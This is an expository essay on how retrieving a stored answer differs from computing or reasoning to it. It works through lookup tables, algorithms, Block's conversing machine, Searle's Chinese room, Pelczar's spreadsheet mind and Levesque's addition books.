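# Lookup and Reasoning: When Retrieving an Answer Differs from Working It Out

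## Lookup, computation and inference

Someone who retrieves an answer finds it already stored in a book, a machine or memory. Someone who computes it carries out a series of operations in which later operations use the results of earlier ones. A schoolchild asked for seven times eight may remember 56, or may start from seven sevens, which is 49, and add another seven, and the teacher hears the same answer in both cases.

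Programmers choose between looking up an answer and computing it to save time or memory. Philosophers of mind ask whether a system that only retrieved answers could think, and psychologists try to find out which method a person is using. More recently, the same issue has come up for large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* frames the dispute as one between abstract reasoning and matching problems to patterns in memorised training data. These discussions all use a few concepts from mathematics, computing and logic.

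### Functions and the methods that produce them

In modern mathematics, a function is a set of input-output pairs in which each input has exactly one output. For the whole numbers from 1 to 4, squaring is the set {(1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9), (4, 16)}. *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus* (Selinger, 2008) calls this view "functions as graphs" and contrasts it with an older view, "functions as rules", in which giving a function means giving a way to calculate it. Most mathematicians use the graph view, partly because it includes functions for which nobody can state a rule. Computer scientists often find rules more useful because they care how much time and memory a calculation needs, which a set of pairs doesn't show.

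The two views count functions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) compares the rule "add 1" with the rule "add 2, then subtract 1". Both take 5 to 6 and agree on every other number, so as sets of pairs they are one function. As rules they are plausibly two, since only the longer one passes through 7 on the way from 5 to 6. Mukund (2004), in lecture notes on programming, points out that all methods of sorting a list have the same set of input-output pairs, but some are far more efficient than others. The textbook chapter *Loops and infinity* likewise warns students that functions are not programs, because more than one program can compute the same function. From here on, "function" means the set of pairs, and "method" or "procedure" means whatever produces the outputs.

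A lookup table is one method among others for getting from an input to the output that a function pairs with it. The function itself, so defined, is a set of pairs, an abstract object that takes up no space and performs no search. Multiplication of whole numbers contains infinitely many pairs, and a person who multiplies on paper finds the product without consulting a list.

### The parts of a lookup table

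A lookup table is a store of input-output pairs together with a procedure for finding the entry that matches an input. The stored inputs are called keys. In a dictionary, the headwords are the keys and the definitions are the entries. The reader supplies the procedure: open the book somewhere, compare the word on the page with the word being looked up, and move forwards or backwards through the alphabet.

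*GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives a programming example. Suppose a program needs the product of two numbers, each between 1 and 100. The programmer can write a routine that multiplies them each time, or can work out all the products in advance and store them in a table of 10,000 entries, indexed by the two numbers. According to the essay, precomputing is a poor choice for multiplication, but it can be worthwhile when a program very often uses a function with few possible inputs, or when computing time is plentiful at startup but scarce once the program is running.

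Finding a stored answer may itself involve some calculation. If the 10,000 products are stored in one long list, row after row, the product of 37 and 58 is at position 36 × 100 + 58, which is 3,658. A program that fetches it does a multiplication and an addition to locate the entry, but it does not multiply 37 by 58. This is still retrieval, because the answer, 2,146, was already stored before the question was asked.

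### Algorithms and intermediate results

*Defining computation*, a chapter of Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science (2019), informally defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for computing an output from an input by following a sequence of elementary steps. Its opening example comes from al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century Persian scholar whose name is the origin of the word. He wanted a number whose square, plus ten times the number, makes 39, or x² + 10x = 39 in modern notation. His method starts by halving the ten to get 5, then multiplies 5 by itself to get 25. Adding 39 gives 64, and the square root of 64 is 8. Subtracting the 5 from the first step gives the answer, 3, which is correct because 9 + 30 = 39.

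The numbers 5, 25, 64 and 8 are intermediate results, which the procedure produces and then uses to reach the answer. The solver needs 25 to get 64, and needs 64 before taking its root. The solver uses the 5 twice, squaring it near the beginning and subtracting it at the end. The instructions also work for equations that al-Khwarizmi did not write down. With 56 in place of 39, the same steps give 5, 25, 81, 9 and finally 4. A table with a single entry, pairing the numbers 10 and 39 with the answer 3, would work just as well for the original problem but would be useless for the altered one.

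Intermediate results are easy to overlook because ordinary notation hides them. Selinger's illustration is the expression (x + y) × z². Spelled out, it tells the reader to let w be x + y, let u be z², and then multiply w by u. With 2, 3 and 4 for x, y and z, w is 5, u is 16 and the result is 80. Neither w nor u appears in the compact formula, and anyone who evaluates it step by step has to produce both. (It does not matter which comes first, as neither depends on the other. Only the final multiplication has to wait.)

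Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, takes a more exact version of the same picture from the mathematical theory of computation. In that theory, a computation is a sequence of strings, each a row of letters from a finite alphabet. Each string after the first follows from the one before it by an instruction from a fixed list. The sequence typically starts with the input, goes through intermediate strings and ends with the output.

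### Inference, and a dictionary with two entries

Al-Khwarizmi's steps turn numbers into other numbers. In an inference, a person reaches one claim, the conclusion, on the basis of others, the premises. Some philosophers hold that the person must also take the premises to support the conclusion, a requirement known as the taking condition.

Suppose a printed dictionary defines "puppy" as "a young dog" and "dog" as "an animal". A reader who looks up either word and reads off its definition is retrieving information. If the reader then combines the two definitions, they can conclude that a puppy is an animal, even if that sentence appears nowhere in the dictionary. To do so, the reader looks up "puppy", picks out "dog" from the definition, looks that up, finds "animal", and connects it to "puppy". The word "dog" is an intermediate result in the same sense that 25 was for al-Khwarizmi.

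Joining the entries also took the knowledge that a young dog is a dog, which is in neither entry. The same kind of step can fail with other adjectives. If a hunter's dictionary defined "decoy" as "a wooden duck" and "duck" as "a bird", the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that a decoy is a bird, because a wooden duck is not a real duck. A competent reader makes the step in the first case and not in the second, probably without noticing that there was a step to make.

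Suppose a reader looks up "puppy" in a printed dictionary and finds "a young dog", then looks up "dog" and finds "an animal". The reader, not the book, seems to connect the two entries and infer that a puppy is an animal. Small changes to the example make this less clear. A programmer could load the same entries into a computer and add a short routine that looks up the main noun of each definition in turn, so that no human reader would have to connect them. Or an editor could work through the chain once and print "a young dog; an animal" under "puppy". A reader of that edition could retrieve what the earlier reader had to infer, and if anyone connected the entries, it was the editor, perhaps years before.

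A misprint that changed the entry for "dog" to "a plant" would affect readers of the two editions differently. A trusting reader who combines the entries for "puppy" and "dog" would conclude that puppies are plants, because that conclusion depends on the "dog" entry. A reader of the expanded edition would still find "an animal" under "puppy". The definition of inference refers to the kind of dependence in the first case.

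### Three questions that people run together

A circuit that looks up its outputs in a table does compute in the formal sense. In computability theory, a function is computable if some Turing machine produces the right output for every input. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. Mathematicians of the period proposed several other definitions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* reports that, to their surprise, all of them picked out the same functions. Computability in this sense is a property of functions and does not depend on the method used to find the output. Every function with finitely many inputs is computable by this standard, and the textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* uses lookup to prove that circuits can compute all finite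 functions. It first builds a circuit, out of elementary logical operations, for a function named LOOKUP, which returns the item at a given position in a list. A circuit can then compute any other finite function by using the input as a position in a list of that function's outputs.

Piccinini is more hesitant because he wants to know which physical systems compute, not merely which functions are computable. He counts calculators and digital computers as clear cases of systems that compute, and hurricanes and digestion as clear cases of systems that do not. He lists lookup tables among the "borderline cases" and allows that their status may be partly open to stipulation. He also accepts that a logic gate, a component that turns one or two binary digits into another, computes in a trivial way, since its operation does not break down into simpler computations. In this report, "computation"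 without qualification has the narrower meaning, in which operations build on one another and a single lookup does not qualify. The meaning that includes a single lookup is called the formal or wider sense.

Whether lookup is reasoning in the ordinary sense remains an open question. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes "reasoning" as an umbrella term that covers deduction, induction, analogy, common sense and more. The essay adds that reasoning often combines several steps of inference and that people usually expect it to be general. Someone who can reason about addition can solve 23 + 37 and any other sum, and can soon add in other number bases after learning about them. In base eight, 23 + 37 is 62, so a stored answer of "60" would be wrong. A pocket calculator computes, but many people would hesitate to say that it reasons. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses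 sensibly by finding every reply in a table, and his example has led many to doubt that sensible replies are enough for thought. The fact that a table can compute any finite function therefore does not show that a table can reason.

A lookup table and an algorithm can give the same output for every input and still work differently. For example, the function "exclusive or" outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. A table with four entries, one for each pair of inputs, covers it completely. *Defining computation* gives an algorithm for the same function, which applies AND to the inputs and reverses the result, applies OR to the inputs, then applies AND to those two values. For the inputs 1 and 0, the first AND gives 0, which is reversed to 1, the OR gives 1, and the final AND gives 1. If the table were sealed in one box and the algorithm in another, an observer who tried all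 four pairs on both boxes could not tell from the outputs which was which. Opening the boxes, timing them, or damaging a part and watching what fails might reveal the answer. But even if an observer had no way of finding out, the two processes would still differ, because only the algorithm produces intermediate results.

People who distinguish retrieving an answer from reasoning to it disagree about what the difference is. Some point to the process inside the system, or more specifically to composition, in which one operation's output becomes another's input. Others point to the size of the lookup table, the origin of its entries, whether different answers draw on shared parts, whether the system adapts when circumstances change, or whether it grasps that its premises support its conclusion. The following sections examine each proposal.

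## Block's machine and whether right answers show thought

For "exclusive or", a box that looks up its outputs will usually do as well as one that works them out. The difference seems to matter more when the box holds a conversation. Many philosophers and computer scientists have thought that if something always replies as sensibly as an intelligent person would, it is intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. Ned Block devised his conversing machine to show that they are wrong. The machine is an answer table, a lookup table with a complete reply to everything anyone can say to it.

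### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to decide which is which. The machine may do anything to mislead the interrogator, while the person tries to help. One of Turing's sample questions is a sum, which the machine answers after a pause of about 30 seconds. In another exchange, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one.

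According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Programs at the end of the century fell far short of this. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that language models have since passed.

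Turing did not say that thinking is the same as succeeding in the game. Jack Copeland points out in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper that Turing allowed for machines that think very differently from people, and that such a machine might lose. Success could then be enough to show thought without being necessary for it. Similarly, spontaneous breathing is enough to show that someone is alive, but a patient on a ventilator is alive too.

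Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against a stronger doctrine that grew out of the Turing test, the behaviourist account of intelligence. Behaviourists hold that to have a mental state is to behave, or tend to behave, in certain ways. Block spends the first part of the paper improving their account of intelligence before he attacks it. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

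Block starts by removing the human judge, because people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so a user who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get back "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Instead of a judge's verdict, Block requires that the replies be sensible. The behaviourist then has to explain "sensible" without mentioning the mind. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block warns that a definition of intelligence that relies on "sensible" may be circular, because "sensible" is itself a mental notion. He lets the behaviourist use the word for the sake of argument.

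He also replaces the behaviourists' usual term "disposition" with "capacity". An intelligent person who is paralysed, or who chooses to act stupid, may have no tendency to give sensible replies but still has the capacity to give them. On the improved account, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those the interrogator could have made but didn't.

This version escapes a standard objection to behaviourism. A good actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any, so pain cannot be just a way of behaving. It is much harder to see how something without intelligence could imitate it perfectly and for a long time. Block tries to describe such a thing with his machine.

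### A tape full of conversations

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had seen the difficulty in 1956. In a passage that Copeland quotes, they take Turing to be defining thought. They object that someone could in principle build a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible inputs. The machine would look up its response to each situation, including everything that had happened so far, in a "dictionary". It would satisfy the definition without thinking in the ordinary sense. They concluded, as McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, that a definition of thinking must involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

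Block begins with every string of sentences that a typist could type, one after another, in an hour. He calls these typable strings. English has finitely many words and typists have a limited speed, so the number of typable strings is finite, though enormous. Most are gibberish, but some read as conversations in which one party, say whoever types the even-numbered sentences, always makes a reasonable contribution. Block calls these sensible strings. His standard is loose enough that nonsense counts as a sensible reply to "Let's see you talk nonsense". He imagines a large, clever and well-funded team picking out all the sensible strings and recording them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the team might model them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her down at a teletype.

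The machine that uses the tape is very simple. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one, types its fourth sentence, and continues this way until the hour is up.

In another version, the team draws up a tree. They write one sensible reply to each opening remark the interrogator might make. Below each reply, they add a branch for everything the interrogator might say next, with one reply to each, and so on. Suppose each party had only three sentences to choose from, and a conversation consisted of two remarks and two replies. There would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 typable strings, but the tree would hold only twelve replies, three to the possible openings and nine to the possible second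 remarks.

Both versions of the machine look up each reply using the whole conversation so far, so the machine can seem to remember things. If the interrogator opens with "My name is Ruth" and asks twenty minutes later "What's my name?", the machine types "Ruth" because the team wrote that reply for conversations that start that way. The machine never picks out the name and stores it. The tree version does keep its place in the tree between turns, but the tape version doesn't need to, since it can search for a match to the full transcript each time.

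A convincing table also has to store pauses. McDermott imagines a judge who asks Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203. She would probably take longer over the division, so a machine that typed every answer at the same speed would reveal that it wasn't her. He suggests storing a time with each character, so that the machine waits as long as Aunt Bertha would have needed to work out the answer.

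Later writers call the machine Blockhead. The glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares Blockhead's method to a lookup in a hash table, a common way for a program to store pairs and find them quickly.

### The steps of the argument

Block's reasoning goes from the machine to a general claim about minds:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
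2. The string-searching machine is logically possible, and it would have that capacity.
3. The machine has no intelligence.
4. So intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly.
5. Such a machine and an intelligent being could have all their actual and possible replies in common and differ in their inner processing. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

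Block calls the final claim psychologism. He admits that he hasn't quite established it, because the replies of a team that writes merely sensible ones need not match any real person's. But he says the team could use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

Psychologism does not require every intelligent being to work as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology works on quite different principles. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour.

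Nobody could build the lookup table, but Block replies that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. Copeland concludes that the table does not refute Turing's own view. He reads Turing as claiming that, as a matter of fact about the actual world, anything that plays the imitation game well is thinking, and the table could exist only in a very different world.

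Block's argument depends most on the premise that the machine has no intelligence. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". McDermott rejects the argument because the table might be a transformed version of an intelligent program, but grants that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees with its conclusion.

### Whose pun is it?

Block also says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers. His argument still allows a machine designed by people to have intelligence of its own. Engineers who built an intelligent machine would presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems. What it did with them would be its own doing, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents did a great deal to produce it. The string-searcher's programmers instead supplied every reply it can give. If it answers a conversation with a clever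 pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation, so the cleverness is that programmer's.

This gives a workable way to tell the cases apart. When a chess program finds a brilliant move, usually nobody in Jones's position thought of it first. But Block says in a footnote that the machine's lack of intelligence doesn't depend on where its answers came from, although his reply makes it sound that way. An identical machine produced by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. Jones's authorship explains how an unintelligent machine can look clever, but it doesn't show that the machine is unintelligent. To show that, Block needs the reader to agree that matching strings against a tape is too simple to be thinking.

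### Jones plays two grandmasters

Another critic might say that Block has just given "intelligent" a new meaning, because people judge intelligence by what others say and do, and he has added a condition about what happens inside. Block answers with a story about chess, which the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply back onto the first, and continues this way to the end. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones will either draw both games or win one and lose the other. Someone watching only one board would think Jones a superb player. That spectator would reconsider after learning his method, without changing what they mean by "good at chess."

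So the ordinary concept already allows that a good performance can mislead. Block adds Hilary Putnam's point about words for natural kinds, that a thing can pass all the usual checks for being an X and turn out not to be one. For example, a metal may look and feel like gold to everyone who handles it and still be something else.

The Jones story answers the charge of redefinition, but it does not refute the behaviourist. Jones's trick fails if one grandmaster leaves, and anyone could expose him by asking him to play a single game, so a behaviourist can say that he never had the capacity to play well. Block's machine is a much harder case because no question would expose it during its hour-long conversation, so people's readiness to dismiss Jones's chess is weak evidence about the machine.

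### If people turned out to work the same way

Suppose psychologists discovered that people also produce their remarks by searching a stored list. It would be strange to conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. But if people who search a list could be intelligent, a machine that does the same could be too.

Block isn't sure what he would say if people turned out to be string-searchers, and he doesn't think it matters. Perhaps "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing goes on in people. If so, the discovery would show that his machine was intelligent after all, and he could accept this without giving up his actual view, just as an atheist can agree that if he were God, then God would exist. Accepting it does no harm to his view as long as people are not in fact string-searchers, and Block finds the idea that they are hard to take seriously. Readers of his paper will easily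 think of objections to it, and nobody supposes that they can do so because someone long ago recorded his sentences, wrote a response to each, and put both into their brains. He thinks the experiments of cognitive psychologists, though crude, also count overwhelmingly against the idea.

Block is probably right about people, but his position is less settled than the joke about the atheist suggests. Elsewhere in the paper he says he would argue that string-searching falls below the minimum for intelligence, much as an idea could never turn out to be a tiger. On that view, people who turned out to be string-searchers would not be intelligent either, and Block would have to say what the minimum is.

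### After the hour is up

The team has to know how long the test will last before it can make the tape, so a test that ends at a random time might seem fairer. Block replies that people have limits too. Few could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. In principle, a table could be made to match any limit that applies to people.

Block's imagined critic then argues that a person and the machine stop for different reasons. Death, boredom or a full memory stops a person, but these interfere with an ability that has no built-in end. Linguists make a similar idealisation when they say that speakers can understand sentences of any length. The machine, however, stops because it has run out of replies. Block agrees that there is probably a real difference here, but he denies that a behaviourist can state it, because describing the idealised person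 means referring to inner processing, namely language mechanisms with unlimited memory and protection from boredom.

This is a good answer to a behaviourist, but other readers may find the admission more useful. In the sixty-first minute, the person goes on as before, while the machine needs somebody to write more tape, so the person has a generality that the machine lacks. Block does describe a variant whose programmers keep extending the strings for ever without seeing what the interrogator types, but the search procedure still contributes nothing to the new replies.

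McDermott notes that the argument also requires that judges cannot compare their conversations. In the tree version, two judges who typed the same remarks would get replies with identical wording and pauses.

### The richness that Block leaves undefined

Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He wishes he could say more, but he has chosen a less ambitious task, which he compares to rejecting a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive. One could do that without having a better definition to offer.

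One clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition, but not to sort the cases in between. Block suggests a hybrid machine that combines relatively few stored trees with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and might do about as well as a bored or distracted person. Presumably it is no more intelligent than the original machine. But one could keep adding better tricks, and then general methods, and Block offers no way to tell when the machine's processing would become rich enough to count as intelligent.

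Near the end of the paper, Block imagines a computer that predicts what someone will type by calculating the movements of every elementary particle in the person's body. It starts from the particles' positions and velocities at one moment and works out each new state from the last, without using a list of replies. It therefore computes in the narrow sense, with a vast number of intermediate results. Block still thinks it is arguably unintelligent, because when the person does philosophy, the computer only mimics them by calculating trajectories. He concedes that he lacks the space to argue for this fully, and many people will feel less sure about this machine than about the tape. If he is right, an immense computation can produce an answer without thought.

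Discussing a related example, Block suggests judging a system by whether the causal relations among its states match those among our mental states. This criterion is more definite than "richness", but the match would have to be loose enough to include the Martians, and Block does not say how loose.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a numerical measure on which Blockhead scores about zero. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each scores log₂ *m* divided by *mb*, the total number of bits stored. A table of 1,024 eight-bit entries scores 10/8,192, or about 0.001, and the score falls as the table grows. But a table with two one-bit entries scores 1/2, even though the search process is just as simple. The measure penalises the size of the table, whereas Block objected to the simplicity of the process.

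### Is the fault in the conversation itself?

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent but disagrees about why. He argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with romantic poetry that another man whispers to him. The words are right, but he is only repeating what he was told to say.

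For this to work, something must be wrong with the machine's side of the conversation even though every reply is sensible. Ben-Yami's earlier paper, *A note on the Chinese room* (1993), suggests what it might be. In John Searle's story, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Ben-Yami objects that the man could not correctly answer "What is the time?" Block's typing machine has the same weakness. Its programmers wrote the replies beforehand, so it can make an excuse or a lucky guess, but it cannot tell the time or say whether it is raining outside. Its remarks depend only on what the interrogator types, whereas an ordinary speaker's also depend on what is going on around them. A behaviourist can fairly call that a defect in how the machine uses language.

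Block considers a similar objection, that the machine would know nothing of recent events. He replies that an intelligent being might not either, and that the team could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has had no news for twenty-five years. This is only a partial answer, because Crusoe could still report what was happening around him, such as whether it was raining.

Block's better answer is that a table could control a robot with senses. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and turn each view into a grid of black and white dots. Only finitely many grids are possible, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time. A team could in principle list every sequence and write a suitable response to each. Such a robot could tell the time from a clock on the wall, because its view of the clock would be part of the sequence it looks up in the table.

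Ben-Yami's objection is much weaker against the robot, because the robot's remarks do depend on its surroundings. If the objection is that other people chose the robot's words, it concerns the robot's history and wouldn't apply to a robot that came about by accident. If the objection is that the robot doesn't mean what it says, the difference must lie in something no possible question would reveal, most obviously the inner process. Ben-Yami could instead accept that the robot understands, as he does for Searle's room once it has a way to tell the time. But then he could no longer agree with Block that the table is unintelligent. His objection does succeed against the machine that only types, so Block needs the robot to answer it.

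### A spreadsheet that believes things

In a more recent reply, *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar accepts that a table could have a mind. He imagines that surgeons remove someone's brain and link the body by radio to a computer with an enormous Excel workbook. At each moment, the computer receives a code for the state of the senses and finds it in the first column of the open sheet. The second column gives a code for what the muscles should do, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The body behaves just as it would have with its old brain, and would do so in any circumstances. Pelczar holds that the resulting creature has the beliefs, desires and intelligence that the person would have had. He argues separately about consciousness.

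Pelczar's main argument starts from the claim that people posit beliefs and desires to explain behaviour. He infers that someone's cognitive properties are the ones most directly responsible for how that person behaves and would behave. He takes these to be the properties that fix how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, since the wiring in between affects behaviour only by affecting that dependence. The workbook has the same input-output properties, so he concludes that it has the same beliefs. Pelczar recognises that an opponent can reply that thinking has as much to do with how the brain does its job as with the fact that it does it, but he says the opponent must explain why the wiring should matter.

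David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had objected that a lookup tree is static, since people have written it all down in advance and only the active point in it moves. Pelczar answers that the workbook's later dispositions do depend on its earlier states, because these determine which sheet is open. He also imagines a demon who wrote down, before Pelczar was born, every way his brain might ever respond. He says the notebook would not stop him from thinking, and that it would make no difference if the demon also used the notes to move his brain from each state to the next. Others complain that a table is hopelessly inefficient. Pelczar replies that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep a suitable temperature, but they still regulate it.

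Pelczar's account of reasoning is less convincing. Someone who infers from a rooster's crowing that the sun is about to rise must believe the conclusion because they believe the premises. Pelczar says the creature meets this condition because its input-output states depend on one another just as the person's do. That is true if dependence means only that the creature comes to have the conclusion whenever it comes to have the premises. The misprinted dictionary involved more than this, because the reader had used the altered entry to reach the conclusion about puppies. If someone altered the cell that makes the creature say it heard a rooster, the cells that make it predict the sunrise would not change.

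Pelczar could fairly answer that a belief is a pattern across many cells, and that changing one of them does not remove it. Even so, an editor who wanted to remove the belief about the rooster from the workbook would also have to correct the sunrise cells by hand.

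## How small lookups add up to a calculation

Block's tape and Pelczar's workbook store every response in full, so a single search finds what to say. Most tables that people use store much less. A child who knows the sums of single digits by heart can add 4,785 and 2,968, a pair she has never seen, by recalling the small sums one at a time and carrying. A step table is a small lookup table, like hers, that a longer procedure reads repeatedly. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque responds to an argument about speaking Chinese by asking whether someone who relies on such a table works out the answer or merely looks it up.

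### The memorised rulebook

Searle makes this argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in return for those he receives, identifying the symbols by their shapes alone. His answers look like a native speaker's to people outside, but he doesn't understand them. He concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand them either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

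Defenders of the computer reply that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. John McCarthy sided with the systems reply in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990). He wrote that the man with the memorised rules would be doing what computers do all the time, running an interpreter, which is a program that carries out the instructions of another program.

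Levesque objects that what the man learns depends on what the book says. Suppose it contained a large Chinese–English manual, with instructions to translate each message into English, think of a reply and translate it back. Anyone who memorised that book would have learned Chinese as a second language. Searle needs a book that lets the man produce the right replies without teaching him Chinese, and Levesque doubts that such a book could exist. Nobody knows what a complete rulebook for Chinese would look like, so he turns to addition, for which he can write one.

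### Book A and Book B

A person who cannot add sits in the Summation Room. Someone passes in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum.

Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person goes to the chapter given by the first number on the sheet, then to the section given by the second, and continues until the numbers run out. The person then copies out the number on that page, which has at most twelve digits. Levesque takes it to be uncontroversial that this isn't adding, any more than phoning a friend for the answer would be. Memorising the book wouldn't change that. But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. A book with only 10²⁰ of the sums would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

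Book B is the size of a pamphlet. One page has a table with ten rows and ten columns, labelled 0 to 9, and the entry where a row meets a column is a two-digit number from 00 to 18. The rest of the book consists of four procedures:

- PROC1 takes two digits and reads the entry for them in the table.
- PROC2 takes one digit and a three-digit number, and uses PROC1 three times to produce a new three-digit number.
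- PROC3 works down a column of twenty digits, using PROC2 on each digit and the three-digit number that the previous use produced.
- PROC4 works through the ten columns from right to left, using PROC3 on each. It writes down the last digit of each result and carries the other two into the next column. At the leftmost column it writes down all three.

Suppose the person is partway down a column, has reached 058, and finds that the next digit is 7. Following PROC2, they look up 7 with 8, the last digit of 058, and get 15, so the last digit of the new number is 5. They then look up the 1 from 15 with 5, the middle digit of 058, and get 06, so the new middle digit is 6. Finally, they look up the 0 from 06 with 0, the first digit of 058, and get 00, so the new first digit is 0. This gives 065 without a lookup of 58 + 7, which isn't in the table.

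The other two procedures are easiest to follow on a shorter list, say 47, 38 and 65. The right-hand column is 7, 8, 5. Starting from 000, PROC3 produces 007, then 015, then 020. PROC4 writes down the 0 and carries 002 into the next column, which is 4, 3, 6. There PROC3 produces 006, 009 and 015, and PROC4 writes 015 to the left of the 0. The result is 0150, which is the correct sum.

On the full task, the person handles ten columns of twenty digits and reads the 100-entry table three times for each digit, for a total of 600 reads.

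Book A also takes its user through many steps, each starting where the last one ended, but those steps only find a page. After two numbers, the user has reached a section that belongs only to those two numbers, so lists that begin with 3 and 5 lead to a different place from lists that begin with 4 and 4. In Book B, both pairs lead to 008. This is a partial sum, an intermediate result like al-Khwarizmi's 25, so the user does the same thing from there in both cases, and the digits that produced it no longer matter.

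### Adding without knowing it

Levesque claims that the person with Book B is literally adding and that anyone who memorised the book would have learned how to add. Most people learned to add at school using procedures much like PROC2, PROC3 and PROC4, and nobody says they are only simulating addition.

The person may not know that this is adding, or even that the marks are numbers, since the book could use unfamiliar symbols in place of the digits. Levesque compares the person to Bob, who speaks French. If French is Alice's first language, then Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language, whether or not he knows that it is hers.

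Levesque himself says that the table is the weakest point in the comparison with school. Children learn their multiplication tables by rote, but many people don't remember learning 7 + 8 that way. To Levesque it feels like moving along a number line. He therefore offers to replace the table with two identical rulers marked from 00 to 19. To combine 7 and 8, the person lines up the start of the first ruler with the 7 on the second, moves along the first to its 8, and reads the 15 next to it on the second. The other three procedures stay the same, because they only need something that returns 15 for 7 and 8, whether that is a table or a pair of rulers.

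### Bigger tables and fewer steps

Levesque uses two more books to test whether Book B's user adds because the table is so small. Book D has a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, labelled 00 to 99, and its procedures take the columns of the list two at a time. This is addition in base 100, with each "digit" written as two characters, and it might suit people with better memories than ours. Someone who worked in binary, by contrast, would need a table with only four entries.

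Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The person starts with a total of zero and uses the device to look up the sum of the total and the first number on the list. The device returns eleven digits. The person writes the leftmost digit, the carry, on scrap paper and keeps the other ten as the new total. After doing this for all twenty numbers, the person has the last ten digits of the answer and follows another page of instructions to get the first two from the carries. Levesque thought that storing so many sums was just within the limit of what anyone could build in 2009.

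| Book | Stored sums | Reads for one list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |
| C | 10²⁰ | 20, and more for the carries |
| D | 10,000 | about 300 |
| B | 100 | 600 |

Levesque says that the users of Books B, C and D all add, even though Book C's table has a billion billion times as many entries as Book B's. His verdict depends on how the person uses the table, not on its size. If the task were to sum only two ten-digit numbers, and the person did it with a single lookup in Book C's table, Levesque would not call that adding, even if the person had memorised all 10²⁰ answers. The same table can therefore be an answer table in one task and a step table in another.

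### The courtesy

Levesque explains these verdicts by generality. Saying that someone can add usually means that the person can add any list of numbers, but Book B as written handles only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Strictly speaking, then, its user knows only how to add lists of that kind. Levesque writes that we extend a "courtesy" when we say the person can add, because we can see how easily the book could be changed to handle lists and numbers of any length. No finite version of Book A could do that, but he thinks Book B might need only one more page.

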